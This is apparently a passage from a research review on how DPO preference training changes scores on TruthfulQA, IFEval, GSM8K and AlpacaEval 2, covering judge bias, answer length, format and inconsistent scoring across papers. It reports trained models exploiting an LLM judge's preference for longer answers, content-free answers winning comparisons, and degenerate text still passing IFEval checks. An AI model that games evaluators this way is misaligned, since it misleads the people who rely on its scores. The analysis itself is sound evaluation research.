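These gains are modest compared with those of the full method, but they are consistent and don't depend on the unusual loss. They also fit the finding by Djuhera and colleagues that removing disputed pairs raises TruthfulQA scores. A real improvement in factuality is a more natural explanation here than a change in style alone, because the labels were about factual correctness and the test looked at whole written answers. However, the labels and the test both depend on one judge.

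The instructions told GPT-4o-mini to mark an answer as not factual if it was wrong, vague, incomplete or unverifiable, so the labels do not measure truth alone. A true but incomplete answer could lose to a fuller one. This probably discouraged the models from saying very little, which is the easiest way to avoid false statements.

F-DPO seems to have done little harm to helpfulness. On the held-out prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated F-DPO's answers as more helpful than ordinary DPO's for all seven models. On AlpacaEval the scores barely changed, except that Llama-3.2-1B improved from 7.11 to 7.60 and Qwen3-8B fell from 8.21 to 8.00. Qwen3-8B also gave more inadequate answers (6%, compared with 3% after ordinary DPO). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that training for factuality can sometimes suppress answers that are well written but uncertain.

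Chaduvula and colleagues say that F-DPO's answers on TruthfulQA overlap less with the reference wording because they are more cautious and concise. Such answers may suit medical questions but not someone who wants a full explanation. The problem of "No comment" also applies here, since a model can reduce its errors by making fewer claims. A helpfulness score from 0 to 10 is a crude way to detect this. Counting the correct and incorrect claims in each answer separately would show whether a model had replaced false statements with true ones or left them out.

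## What happens to the scores that a program checks, GSM8K and IFEval?

On GSM8K and IFEval, a model has to write a whole answer, which a program then marks. This makes both scores harder to raise by accident than scores on the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, where a model can gain without writing anything. However, neither program checks everything a person would.

DPO also affects the two scores differently. When Djuhera and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on five datasets each, GSM8K rose in all ten runs, by up to 6 points. Changes in IFEval ranged from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of 10.

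### How IFEval marks an answer

IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), uses 25 types of instruction that a short program can check. These include limits on the number of words or paragraphs, required and forbidden keywords, text entirely in capitals, a fixed closing phrase, and output in JSON, a format for structured data. IFEval leaves out instructions such as "Write with a funny tone", which are hard to mark because people disagree about what counts as following them.

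They attached one to three of these instructions to each basic request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited the prompts by hand, ending with 541 prompts. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) counts 305 prompts with one instruction, 179 with two and 57 with three, which makes 834 instructions in all.

Zhou and colleagues report four scores. The score by instruction is the share of all instructions that the model followed, and the score by prompt is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. Each is calculated with both strict and loose marking. Strict marking checks only the answer as it stands. Loose marking also checks the answer after removing its first line, its last line, the asterisks used for bold or italic text, or any combination of these. Under loose marking, an instruction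 passes if any of the eight versions follows it.

Suppose the prompt is to say whether people use only a tenth of their brains, in at most 20 words and with no commas. The model writes "Sure, here is the answer:" on one line and "No. Scans show activity throughout the brain." on the next.

| Marking | At most 20 words | No commas | Score by instruction | Score by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Pass (12 words) | Fail (comma after "Sure") | 1 of 2 | 0 |
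| Loose | Pass | Pass (without the first line) | 2 of 2 | 1 |

Under loose marking, a harmless opening line doesn't make an answer fail, but an answer that is too long can pass if removing a line brings it under the limit. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat loose marking as a supplement to strict marking.

The choice of IFEval score matters when comparing papers. In 2023, the same set of GPT-4 answers scored 76.9% by prompt with strict marking and 85.4% by instruction with loose marking. That 8.5-point difference is larger than most of the changes DPO causes. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) uses the strict score by prompt, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four scores. Reported starting scores can also differ for the same model. Melikidze and colleagues give 71.3 for the SFT version of Tulu 3, and Pan and colleagues give 74.3.

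One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words. Giving the wrong name would not lower any of the four IFEval scores.

### Why a judge may prefer an answer that breaks a word limit

Most preference labels come from an LLM judge, which doesn't apply IFEval's rules. Suppose a prompt limits the answer to 80 words. One answer is correct and plain, with 78 words. The other is also correct, but has 110 words because it adds background and an example.

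The instructions that Melikidze and colleagues gave their judge would allow an answer that exceeds a prompt's length limit to beat a shorter one that obeys it. For instruction following, the short answer would get 5 out of 5, and the long one would get 4 if the judge treated the extra length as a "minor deviation". For helpfulness, a correct and useful answer gets 3, and an in-depth, comprehensive one gets 5. If both answers score 5 for truthfulness and honesty, the short one averages 4.5 and the long one 4.75. DPO would then train the model to exceed the limit, although IFEval would fail the longer answer.

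The judge may not detect that the answer is too long, because Melikidze and colleagues made it give its rating immediately, as a single digit, without any reasoning in which it could count words. They left out reasoning because it made the judge so certain of its ratings that many answers tied. With reasoning, the judge picked the preferred answer in 73.5% of pairs, compared with 76.7% without it.

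*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 160 prompts with an exact requirement, such as answering without the letter "u". Each prompt comes with four answers, and a program confirmed that only one of them meets the requirement, so guessing would score 25%.

ActiveUltraFeedback's judge scored 36.9% on this part, which is about 59 prompts, where choosing at random would get 40. It scored 85.1% on the factual part, which also has four answers per prompt. If the judge identified the right answer to some prompts and chose at random on the rest, it identified 16% of the answers on exact requirements and 80% on facts. Its labels therefore carry much more information about facts than about exact requirements.

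Other judges had the same weakness in 2025. Malik and colleagues report scores of 41.9% for Claude Opus 4 and 61.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on exact requirements. But these requirements are harder than most of IFEval's, so a judge that can't find every "u" in a paragraph may still detect that an answer isn't in JSON.

### Does the judge's weakness explain the fall in IFEval?

MaxMin pairs the best-rated of 30 answers with the worst-rated. It produced the widest quality gaps in ActiveUltraFeedback, but the IFEval score fell by 1.6 points, or about nine prompts. A simple explanation is that the judge's ratings mostly reflected accuracy and thoroughness, so DPO made the model more thorough and less careful about exact limits.

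However, DRTS used the same judge and produced gaps almost as wide. It raised IFEval by 5.0 points in the main run and by an average of 2.5 points over five repeated runs. Melikidze and colleagues also tried the rules on other sets of prompts, with the same judge and answering models. The table gives the changes in IFEval in percentage points.

| Rule | UltraFeedback prompts (61,000) | Skywork prompts (80,000) | UltraFeedback and Skywork (140,000) | Tulu 3 prompts (272,000) |
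|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | −1.6 | −1.1 | +2.3 | +6.7 |
| DRTS | +5.0 | +1.2 | +1.5 | +5.8 |
| DeltaUCB | +2.5 | +1.3 | +3.9 | +5.6 |
| DeltaQwen | +4.7 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | −0.1 | +5.4 | +3.2 | +5.2 |
| Random | +2.8 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +4.1 |

MaxMin did worst on UltraFeedback's prompts and best on Tulu 3's. The judge was the same for both, so its weakness can't explain the reversal. The prompts probably can, since about a third of Tulu 3's come from sets designed to include constraints. A pair can't teach the model to obey a constraint if its prompt contains none, however good the judge is. When there is a constraint, the worst of 30 answers may violate it so badly that even a weak judge rates it low. The Tulu 3 set is also more than four times as large, which may account for part of the difference.

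Changing the judge has a smaller effect. *Tulu 3* compares five models, each trained on a different judge's labels for the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers. Their IFEval scores ranged from 58.2, with Llama 3.1 70B as judge, to 60.4, with GPT-4o. All five judges may be poor at checking exact constraints, but this comparison gives no reason to expect a big gain from a generally stronger judge.

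### Preference pairs aimed at constraints

The Tulu 3 team also made pairs specifically to improve IFEval scores. TuluDPO contains three such sets:

- Persona IF has 19,890 pairs. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one of its constraints, so that an answer to the new prompt would break the original one. That answer became the rejected one.
- IF-augmented has 65,530 pairs. The team added constraints from IFEval's list to ordinary prompts, collected answers from several models, and had GPT-4o rate them in the usual way.
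- WildChat IF has 10,792 pairs. Its prompts come from real conversations with chatbots in which GPT-4 found that the user had set a constraint.

Together they make up 35% of the mixture. This is probably the main reason TuluDPO raised the Llama model's IFEval score by 7.9 points in the comparison by Djuhera and colleagues, while UltraFeedback alone lowered it.

The team tested some of these sets separately. Adding Persona IF significantly raised the IFEval score above the baseline mixture's, with little loss in other skills. In one comparison of mixtures, it lowered the average over all the benchmarks from 62.27 to 61.99.

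For another test, they made over 66,000 more pairs in the IF-augmented style and used a program to check whether the chosen answers met the constraints. Only about 26,000 pairs passed. In the other roughly 60%, the answer GPT-4o had rated highest broke at least one constraint. In some of these cases no answer may have met every constraint, and in others GPT-4o may have rated a compliant answer lower.

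Training on the 26,000 checked pairs raised the IFEval score by only one point and slightly lowered the average. A program had confirmed that every chosen answer was compliant, but it hadn't checked the rejected answers. If both answers in a pair stay under the word limit, the model learns nothing about word limits from that pair. Persona IF avoids this problem because its rejected answers are meant to break a constraint. Pan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since IFEval didn't improve when they trained a model only on good answers.

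Combining Persona IF with the checked version of IF-augmented gave the best IFEval score but a lower average score, so the team used Persona IF with the unchecked version instead. Many of the chosen answers in the unchecked version probably break a constraint, but they may still be useful if the rejected answers break more constraints.

A stricter approach is to check both answers. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) made pairs in which the chosen answer met every constraint and the rejected one broke at least one. They gave each prompt up to five constraints and took answers from five models. Qwen-72B did best but met every constraint in only 26% of its answers, and Llama3-8B did so in 6%. With prompts this demanding, often neither of the two answers a judge compares will meet every constraint.

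### Do the gains carry over to unseen constraints?

IF-augmented uses the constraint types in IFEval. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* reports that the collection from which the Persona IF pairs were made uses them too. Training on these sets gives the model practice on the same kinds of question as the test, without revealing the test questions.

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test how much of the skill is general. Its 300 prompts use 58 constraint types that aren't in IFEval, such as writing two statements for every question. They added these constraints to requests from unreleased WildChat conversations, which models are unlikely to have trained on. The table compares versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on both tests.

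| Version of Tulu 3 | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| After SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Final release, with reinforcement learning added | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| DPO version with further training on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 |

DPO added 8.3 points on IFEval and 4.8 on IFBench. The difference is larger as a share of failures, since DPO removed 31% of them on IFEval but only 6% on IFBench. The IFBench gain is only about 14 prompts out of 300, so its true size is uncertain. Some of the skill seems to carry over to IFBench, but much less than the IFEval score suggests.

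The DPO model's accuracy varied even across familiar types of instruction. It followed 94.2% of IFEval's format instructions but only 68.6% of its length instructions. It scored 7.0% on the IFBench constraints that involve choosing or arranging particular words.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's short list of constraints. The low IFBench scores alone don't prove this, because the new constraints may be harder. In a more convincing experiment, they trained models on IFEval's own constraint types but with different numbers, for example setting a maximum of between 20 and 40 sentences when the test would set one between 1 and 20. These models did consistently worse than models trained on the test's range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's numbers did as well as those trained on the test's range, and often better. The models had evidently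 learned something closer to writing a familiar length than a general ability to count sentences.

The last row of the table comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded the model for each constraint it met. The training included 29 further types of constraint that appear in neither test. Using a wider variety of constraints helped, and so did putting up to five or six in one prompt, although neither test uses more than three. These results show that a model of this size can learn to handle unfamiliar constraints much better, but not that it could do so from preference pairs.

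Newer tests mostly extend the same idea to other tasks. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* describes two. MathIF adds constraints to mathematics problems, and ReasonIF applies them to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. All 15 constraint types in MathIF are in the style of IFEval, so a model trained on IFEval's list probably has an advantage on MathIF too. IFBench remains in use, for example in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

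### Obeying a constraint is not the same as doing what was asked

Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A usable recipe almost has to repeat words such as "the" or "cream". Most models write a good recipe but break the rule, while models rewarded in training for meeting constraints tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. IFEval would score the second kind of answer higher, even though most cooks would prefer the first.

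The same trade-off appears in the scores. The further training that raised IFEval from 81.1 to 92.2 lowered AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest combining the program's reward with one from a model trained on preferences, so that the quality of the answer also counts.

*VerIF* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that combines a program's checks with an LLM judge. Removing the program's checks lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.2 but raised the score on CFBench, an instruction-following test marked by a judge, from 72 to 73. Removing the judge instead lowered CFBench to 59 and IFEval to 74.7. Rewarding checkable constraints evidently does little for instructions that only a judge can assess.

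A failed training run in ActiveUltraFeedback shows that an IFEval score can mean little on its own. Melikidze and colleagues also trained models with IPO, another method that uses preference pairs. With the pairs chosen by InfoMax, training failed badly, and scores on both GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2 fell to 0.1%. The model still scored about 40% on IFEval, since useless text can easily satisfy instructions such as using no commas or staying below a word limit. Its TruthfulQA score rose by 9.7 points.

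Researchers also need other benchmarks to test instructions in the ordinary sense. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024) used FollowBench for this purpose. FollowBench covers instructions about style and the situation described in the prompt, among others, and relies on a strong LLM judge. The judge's weaknesses therefore affect the scores again, but an answer at least has to make sense to pass.

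Developers have continued to train for IFEval directly. In *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), an automated system creates new training examples for IFEval and keeps the answers that pass the official checks. The paper acknowledges that an answer can pass these checks and still be factually wrong.

### How GSM8K finds the answer

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. The marking program takes one number from each written solution and ignores the steps, so a lucky guess scores the same as a sound calculation.

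A program can mark a correct answer wrong because it fails to extract the right number from the response. Strict extraction accepts a number only in an expected place, usually after a set marker or phrase at the end. Flexible extraction takes the last number in the text. Suppose a question asks how many buns are left after a baker fills three trays with 12 buns each and sells 20 buns. A model might write, "There are 16 buns left, 4 more than one tray holds." The answer is right, but strict extraction finds no marker and flexible extraction returns 4, so both mark it wrong.

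Testers often put a few solved problems in the prompt to show the model what an answer should look like. Djuhera and colleagues used five for GSM8K and four for MATH. The examples reduce the problem, but a model trained to chat may still answer in its own style. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* also stops GSM8K answers at 512 tokens, and a model that has learned to explain everything at length could reach that limit before it gives the result.

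### Why pairs with little mathematics can raise the score

One explanation is the format of the answers. If the chosen answers usually end with a clear statement of the result, DPO makes such endings more common on every subject, and the program marks fewer correct answers as wrong.

DPO may also encourage the model to write out more steps. Judges tend to favour explained answers, even to questions that have nothing to do with mathematics, and the habit of explaining could carry over to mathematics problems. In the bakery problem, a model that first writes that three trays hold 36 buns then only has to subtract 20, instead of doing both calculations without writing anything down.

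The remaining possibility is that the model learns from the mathematics prompts in the mixture, since TuluDPO has far more of them than UltraFeedback. But mathematics prompts don't guarantee a gain. The Tulu 3 team made preference pairs specifically for mathematics, just as Persona IF targets constraints. These pairs didn't improve the mathematics scores and slightly lowered the average, so the team left them out.

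The next table shows the score changes, in percentage points, for the two models that Djuhera and colleagues had given the same SFT.

| Training data | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, Qwen | MATH, Llama | MATH, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | +3.3 | +5.6 | +10.6 | +6.9 |
| ORPO | +5.8 | +6.1 | +8.3 | +5.7 |
| UltraFeedback | +2.3 | +3.7 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| HelpSteer | +0.7 | +0.6 | +2.8 | +1.5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | +0.2 | +1.0 | +3.0 | +0.1 |

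The two datasets with the most mathematics pairs gave the largest gains on both tests and both models. This is good evidence that mathematics prompts contribute, although these two datasets differ from the others in many ways. The failure of the Tulu 3 team's own mathematics pairs suggests that how the two answers in a pair differ also matters.

### How much of the jump in MATH is format?

TuluDPO nearly doubled the Llama model's MATH score, from 12.08 to 22.66, but the model still failed more than three quarters of the problems. The gains on MATH and GSM8K are more similar than they look, because TuluDPO removed 12% of the model's failures on MATH and 14% on GSM8K.

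The code pairs give a rough idea of how much of a score gain could come from format. They contain no mathematics problems, yet training on them raised the Llama model's MATH score by 3.0 points. Its GSM8K score hardly changed, so it probably hadn't become better at arithmetic. MATH is more sensitive to format than GSM8K, because many of its answers are fractions or algebraic expressions that can be written in several ways. A model that became more consistent in writing its final answers could gain on MATH and not on GSM8K.

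The Qwen model started with a much higher MATH score, 36.21, and gained almost nothing from the code pairs. This would make sense if it already presented its answers in the expected form. TuluDPO still raised its score by 6.9 points, and better formatting is unlikely to explain that gain.

About three points of the Llama model's gain could therefore come from changes in format, and possibly more, since UltraFeedback added 6.7 points with very few mathematics pairs. But those 6.7 points may include the benefit of writing out more steps, which makes the model better at solving problems even if it has learned no new mathematics. The code pairs might also have taught the Llama model to work more methodically.

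Marking the answers from before and after DPO again, and counting those that reach the right result but lose the mark because of how it is written, would give a much better estimate. If that number fell sharply after DPO, format would be the main cause of the higher score, but if it stayed about the same, the model would be solving more problems.

### When does preference training lower GSM8K?

Scores rarely fell with DPO in the recent experiments. Melikidze and colleagues tried nine selection rules on four sets of prompts, and GSM8K fell in only one of the 36 combinations, by 1.0 point. The Tulu 3 team saw a slight decline when they enlarged UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by making more pairs from the same prompts, but the average over all benchmarks stayed about the same.

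Other training methods can lower scores more than DPO does with the same data. Melikidze and colleagues trained models with DPO and with SimPO on the pairs selected by DTS, each of which consists of two highly rated answers. The table shows the results.

| Method | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +1.1 | +3.4 | +3.7 |
| SimPO | −5.8 | −14.7 | +53.6 |

SimPO lowered the GSM8K score with three of the nine rules and the IFEval score with eight. SimPO has no reference model to limit how far training changes the model, so the model can move further from what it already did well. The DTS pairs may make this worse, because making a good rejected answer less probable can also make the correct steps in it less probable.

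Over five runs on UltraFeedback's original pairs, SimPO raised GSM8K by an average of 3.3 points and IFEval by 1.9. With the DTS pairs, both scores fell, although an LLM judge preferred the model's answers far more often than before.

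## Why does AlpacaEval 2 move so much more than the others?

Four of the nine selection rules in ActiveUltraFeedback raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by between 26 and 32 points. With the same prompts and DPO, no rule raised any of the other three scores by more than 15 points. Given how AlpacaEval 2 works, its larger gains could mean that the models became much better at answering everyday requests, or that they picked up habits that an LLM judge scores highly.

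### How the win rate is calculated

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, chosen to resemble what people typed into a public demonstration of Alpaca, an early open chat model. The tested model answers each prompt. An LLM judge compares that answer with one from a fixed reference model, presented in random order, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

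*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as both the reference model and the judge. GPT-4 Turbo is also the default judge in the benchmark's software package, Tatsu Lab's *alpaca eval*. The reference answers come from the version that OpenAI released in November 2023, so a score of 50% means that the judge rates a model's answers as highly as those of a leading model from that year.

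The benchmark's designers randomised the order of the answers from the start, but they left length alone because people had shown a similar liking for longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public ranking, it turned out that developers could exploit this bias in the judge far more than they probably could in people. Dubois and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three things: the model, the difference in length and the prompt. With the reference model's own terms left out, it reads

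$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{L - L_{\text{ref}}}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right).$$

- θ is the tested model's general strength against the reference model.
- *L* and *L*_ref are the lengths of the two answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between them across the prompts.
- φ is how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length.
- γ_x is the difficulty of prompt *x* for the reference model, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the tested model's chances.

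The tanh function keeps the length feature between −1 and 1, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the whole length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over the 805 prompts.

Two hypothetical models of equal strength, both with θ = −1 and φ = 0.8, answer a prompt where the last term is zero. One model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer, and the other's is one standard deviation shorter.

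| | Wordy model | Terse model |
|---|---|---|
| Length term | +0.61 | −0.61 |
| Sum inside σ | −0.39 | −1.61 |
| Chance of winning, with the length term | 40% | 17% |
| Chance of winning, without it | 27% | 27% |

The correction was large for real models too. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about two thirds as long as the reference model's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote even shorter answers and climbed 20 places in the ranking. Open models that had gone through preference training lost the most places, which Dubois and colleagues see as a sign that these models had been exploiting the judge's bias towards longer answers.

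### What length control leaves behind

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking the same models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows the win rates for four of their six models, in per cent.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Controlled, concise | Controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
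| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |

The correction worked very well for the first two models. For the other two, it only narrowed the gap between concise and detailed answers from 14 or 15 points to about 12. Dubois and colleagues report that the spread fell from 25% to 10%, but they measure it relative to the average score, and the correction raised most scores. Compared with the standard prompt, asking for detail raised the controlled win rate by 3.6 points for GPT-4 and 5.0 for Claude 2.1, without any training. Part of that increase may reflect better answers, since a detailed answer can contain more useful information.

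*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression also needs each model to write some short answers and some long ones. The benchmark doesn't check for this. If a model's answers were several standard deviations longer than the reference answers on every prompt, tanh would always be close to 1. The length term would then be effectively constant, and the regression couldn't separate it from the model's strength, θ.

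The fitting procedure makes this problem slightly worse. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on φ so that the regression explains results by the model's strength first and by length only afterwards. This was meant to stop developers from raising their scores by shortening their models' weak answers. If a model is always wordy, though, the penalty would attribute much of the judge's length bonus to the model's strength, leaving that bonus in the controlled score. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests that something like this distorted one of its own results, and proposes prompting such models for shorter or longer answers to supply the missing variation in length.

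The correction also covers only length. Earlier research found that LLM judges respond to lists as well, and a list can win a comparison without making an answer longer. Researchers have also shown that answers with no useful content can win on AlpacaEval 2.

### How much does the low starting score explain?

The starting model in ActiveUltraFeedback had a win rate of only 8.3% on AlpacaEval 2, so it had far more room to improve there than on the other benchmarks. The table adjusts for this in two ways, using the results for DRTS, one of the rules that pair a very good answer with a very bad one. The third column gives the gain as a share of the largest possible gain, and the last column gives the change in the odds, which are the score divided by the difference between 100% and the score.

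| Benchmark | Before and after DPO | Share of the possible gain | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 → 61.1 | 27% | 1.8 |
| IFEval | 71.3 → 76.3 | 17% | 1.3 |
| GSM8K | 75.8 → 81.3 | 23% | 1.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 8.3 → 34.2 | 28% | 5.7 |

As a share of the possible gain, AlpacaEval 2 moved only slightly more than TruthfulQA. But a low starting score leaves more room to improve without making improvement easier. In AlpacaEval 2's regression, raising a model's strength by 1 would take its score from 50% to 73%, but from 8.3% to only about 20%, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at the bottom. A given improvement should therefore look smaller in percentage points when the starting score is low. Measured by the change in odds, which corrects for this, AlpacaEval 2 still moved much more than the other three benchmarks.

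AlpacaEval 2 compares each answer with one from a single opponent, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The judge assesses the whole answer, so a model that learns to open more directly or add an example can improve its chances on hundreds of prompts. On GSM8K, a clearer explanation doesn't raise the score if the final number is still wrong.

AlpacaEval 2's fixed opponent, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, also becomes easier to beat over time. The pool of answers in ActiveUltraFeedback includes many from models released well after that date, and a small model can learn to imitate them. When Melikidze and colleagues used SimPO instead of DPO, one version of their 8-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 65% against GPT-4 Turbo. The same training lowered its IFEval score by 4.2 points, so the win rate is poor evidence that the model had become better than GPT-4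 Turbo in general.

### Longer answers

DPO can make answers much longer even when the chosen answers in the training data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences, one for conversations and one for summaries. In the conversation data, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens, about 5% longer than the rejected answers' 75.7. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β, which let the model move further from its starting point, produced longer answers.

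To find out how much of the improvement depended on length, Park and colleagues added a length penalty to the loss. In the notation used earlier, with |*y*| for the number of tokens in an answer, the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. The value inside the logistic function then starts at 1 instead of 0, and the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns most from pairs whose chosen answer is the shorter one.

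Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the chosen answers in the data. On the conversations, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, but the answers kept getting longer. With the length penalty, answer length hardly changed at first, and the win rate rose steadily over two passes. The final model had a higher win rate than the ordinary DPO model, with answers almost half as long.

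Ordinary DPO therefore exploited length first, but the model could win without longer answers, even with a judge known to favour them. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) supports this with another modified loss, which made answers 10 to 40% shorter and improved performance. Neither experiment shows how much longer the answers in ActiveUltraFeedback became. Park and colleagues also used a small model, short answers and human labels, so their figures may not apply to pairs rated by an LLM.

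They give another reason to suspect length. On the training answers, the reward implied by the model's probabilities had little relation to length, but on the model's own answers, length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in that reward. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the implied reward adds up a term for every token, and those terms are positive on average in text the trained model writes itself. Longer answers would therefore tend to get higher totals even if the model had no preference for length.

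### Does the gain come from training on a judge's labels?

LLM judges label most preference data and also score AlpacaEval 2. If both judges prefer the same kinds of answers, DPO directly trains the model to write answers that score well on the benchmark. UltraFeedback is the clearest case, because GPT-4 rated its answers and wrote some of them, and GPT-4 Turbo is AlpacaEval 2's default judge and reference model. ActiveUltraFeedback has a similar overlap within its training data, because its judge, Qwen3-235B, was one of the 30 models whose answers it rated.

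If this explanation is right, the gains should be largest when a judge supplies the labels. As a test, the table compares five sets of preference pairs, all used to train the SFT version of Tulu 3.

| Source of the labels | Pairs | Change in AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's ratings | UltraFeedback's original pairs | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B's ratings | DRTS pairs | +25.9 |
| A Skywork reward model | Best and worst of five answers | +23.8 |
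| Size of the answering model | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | +23.9 |
| Size of the answering model | Qwen3 32B over 0.6B (DeltaQwen) | +31.6 |

The first two results and the last come from Melikidze and colleagues, the third from Pan and colleagues, and the fourth from Geng and colleagues. Each group did its own scoring, so small differences between the rows mean little.

The biggest gain in the table came from pairs that no judge had labelled, and the smallest from pairs labelled by GPT-4, so a large gain doesn't require the same judge for labelling and scoring. Sharing a judge could still increase the gain, but the table can't show by how much because the datasets differ in their answers as well as their labels. A cleaner experiment would have two judges label the same pairs, train one model on each set of labels and have both judges score both models. If each judge preferred the model trained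 on its own labels, the difference would measure the effect of sharing a judge.

The answers can also teach a model the style that LLM judges prefer. Qwen3 32B may already write in that style, and a model that learns to write like it would then score higher no matter who supplied the labels. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that SFT on the best answers alone raised AlpacaEval 2 scores almost as much as DPO did.

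### The style of recent models

Melikidze and colleagues compared older and newer answers to the same prompts. They trained their starting model on UltraFeedback's original pairs, with answers from 2023, and on new pairs, with answers from their pool of 30 newer models. Both sets follow UltraFeedback's selection rule. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Answers | TruthfulQA | IFEval | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
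|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's original models | +5.5 | +2.5 | +3.9 | +3.0 |
| 30 newer models | +3.9 | −0.1 | +3.7 | +7.2 |

The newer answers more than doubled the gain on AlpacaEval 2, but they did no better on the other benchmarks and did worse on two of them. If the newer answers had been better in every way, the other scores should have risen too. The judge changed from GPT-4 to Qwen3-235B at the same time, so some of the difference may come from the labels.

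DeltaQwen's results also suggest that style matters. Of the nine rules, DeltaQwen gave the largest AlpacaEval 2 gains on all four sets of prompts, ranging from 29.1 to 38.6 points. Yet on the UltraFeedback prompts, Qwen3-235B rated DeltaQwen's chosen answers well below MaxMin's. A likely reason is that DeltaQwen's chosen answers all share one model's layout and tone, which DPO can exaggerate, while MaxMin's come from many models.

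Some of the tone comes from the instructions given to the answering models. Melikidze and colleagues drew one of three principles at random for each answer, and an example of their instructions for helpfulness asks for content that is "positive, interesting, engaging, educational, and helpful". The trained model can adopt this tone by default. An LLM judge may well reward it on AlpacaEval 2, but it won't help the model solve mathematics word problems.

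None of this evidence completely separates style from substance. Removing the largest models from the pool cut the AlpacaEval 2 gain by more than half, but large models have more knowledge as well as a different writing style. The regression of Dubois and colleagues could help, because it can control for any measurable feature. Researchers could add terms for headings, lists and bold text, set them to zero along with the length term, and see how much of the gain remains.

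### Scores from different papers

Researchers report different AlpacaEval 2 scores for the same starting model, even before DPO. For the SFT version of Tulu 3, Melikidze and colleagues report 8.3%, Geng and colleagues 12.2%, and Pan and colleagues 12.7%. The difference must come from how the researchers generated or scored the answers.

One possible cause is that the lowest figure is a raw win rate and the others are length-controlled. Models with short answers score lower on the raw version, and the correction raised Alpaca 7B, for example, from 2.6% to 5.9%. Jessica Lam, one of Melikidze's co-authors, analysed whether other judge models would be valid for AlpacaEval 2, so the team may have replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, which could also change the score. The limit on answer length can matter too. *RainbowPO* (2024) allows up to 4,096 new tokens per answer, and a lower limit could cut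 long answers short.

The differences are even larger after training. The next table compares the gains two teams report from DPO on TuluDPO's original pairs, again starting from the SFT version of Tulu 3.

| Benchmark | Melikidze and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +4.6 | +9.3 |
| IFEval | +6.9 | +9.1 |
| GSM8K | +3.7 | +8.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | +2.0 | +20.6 |

Differences in training probably explain why the first team's gains are smaller on every benchmark. But their gains are 45 to 76% of the second team's on the first three benchmarks and only about 10% on AlpacaEval 2. The scoring method is a likely reason for the larger gap on AlpacaEval 2, though that benchmark may also be more sensitive to how long and how strongly a model is trained. The selection rules within ActiveUltraFeedback can still be compared with each other if the team scored every model the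 same way, but a 26-point gain in ActiveUltraFeedback can't be compared directly with a 24-point gain in another paper.

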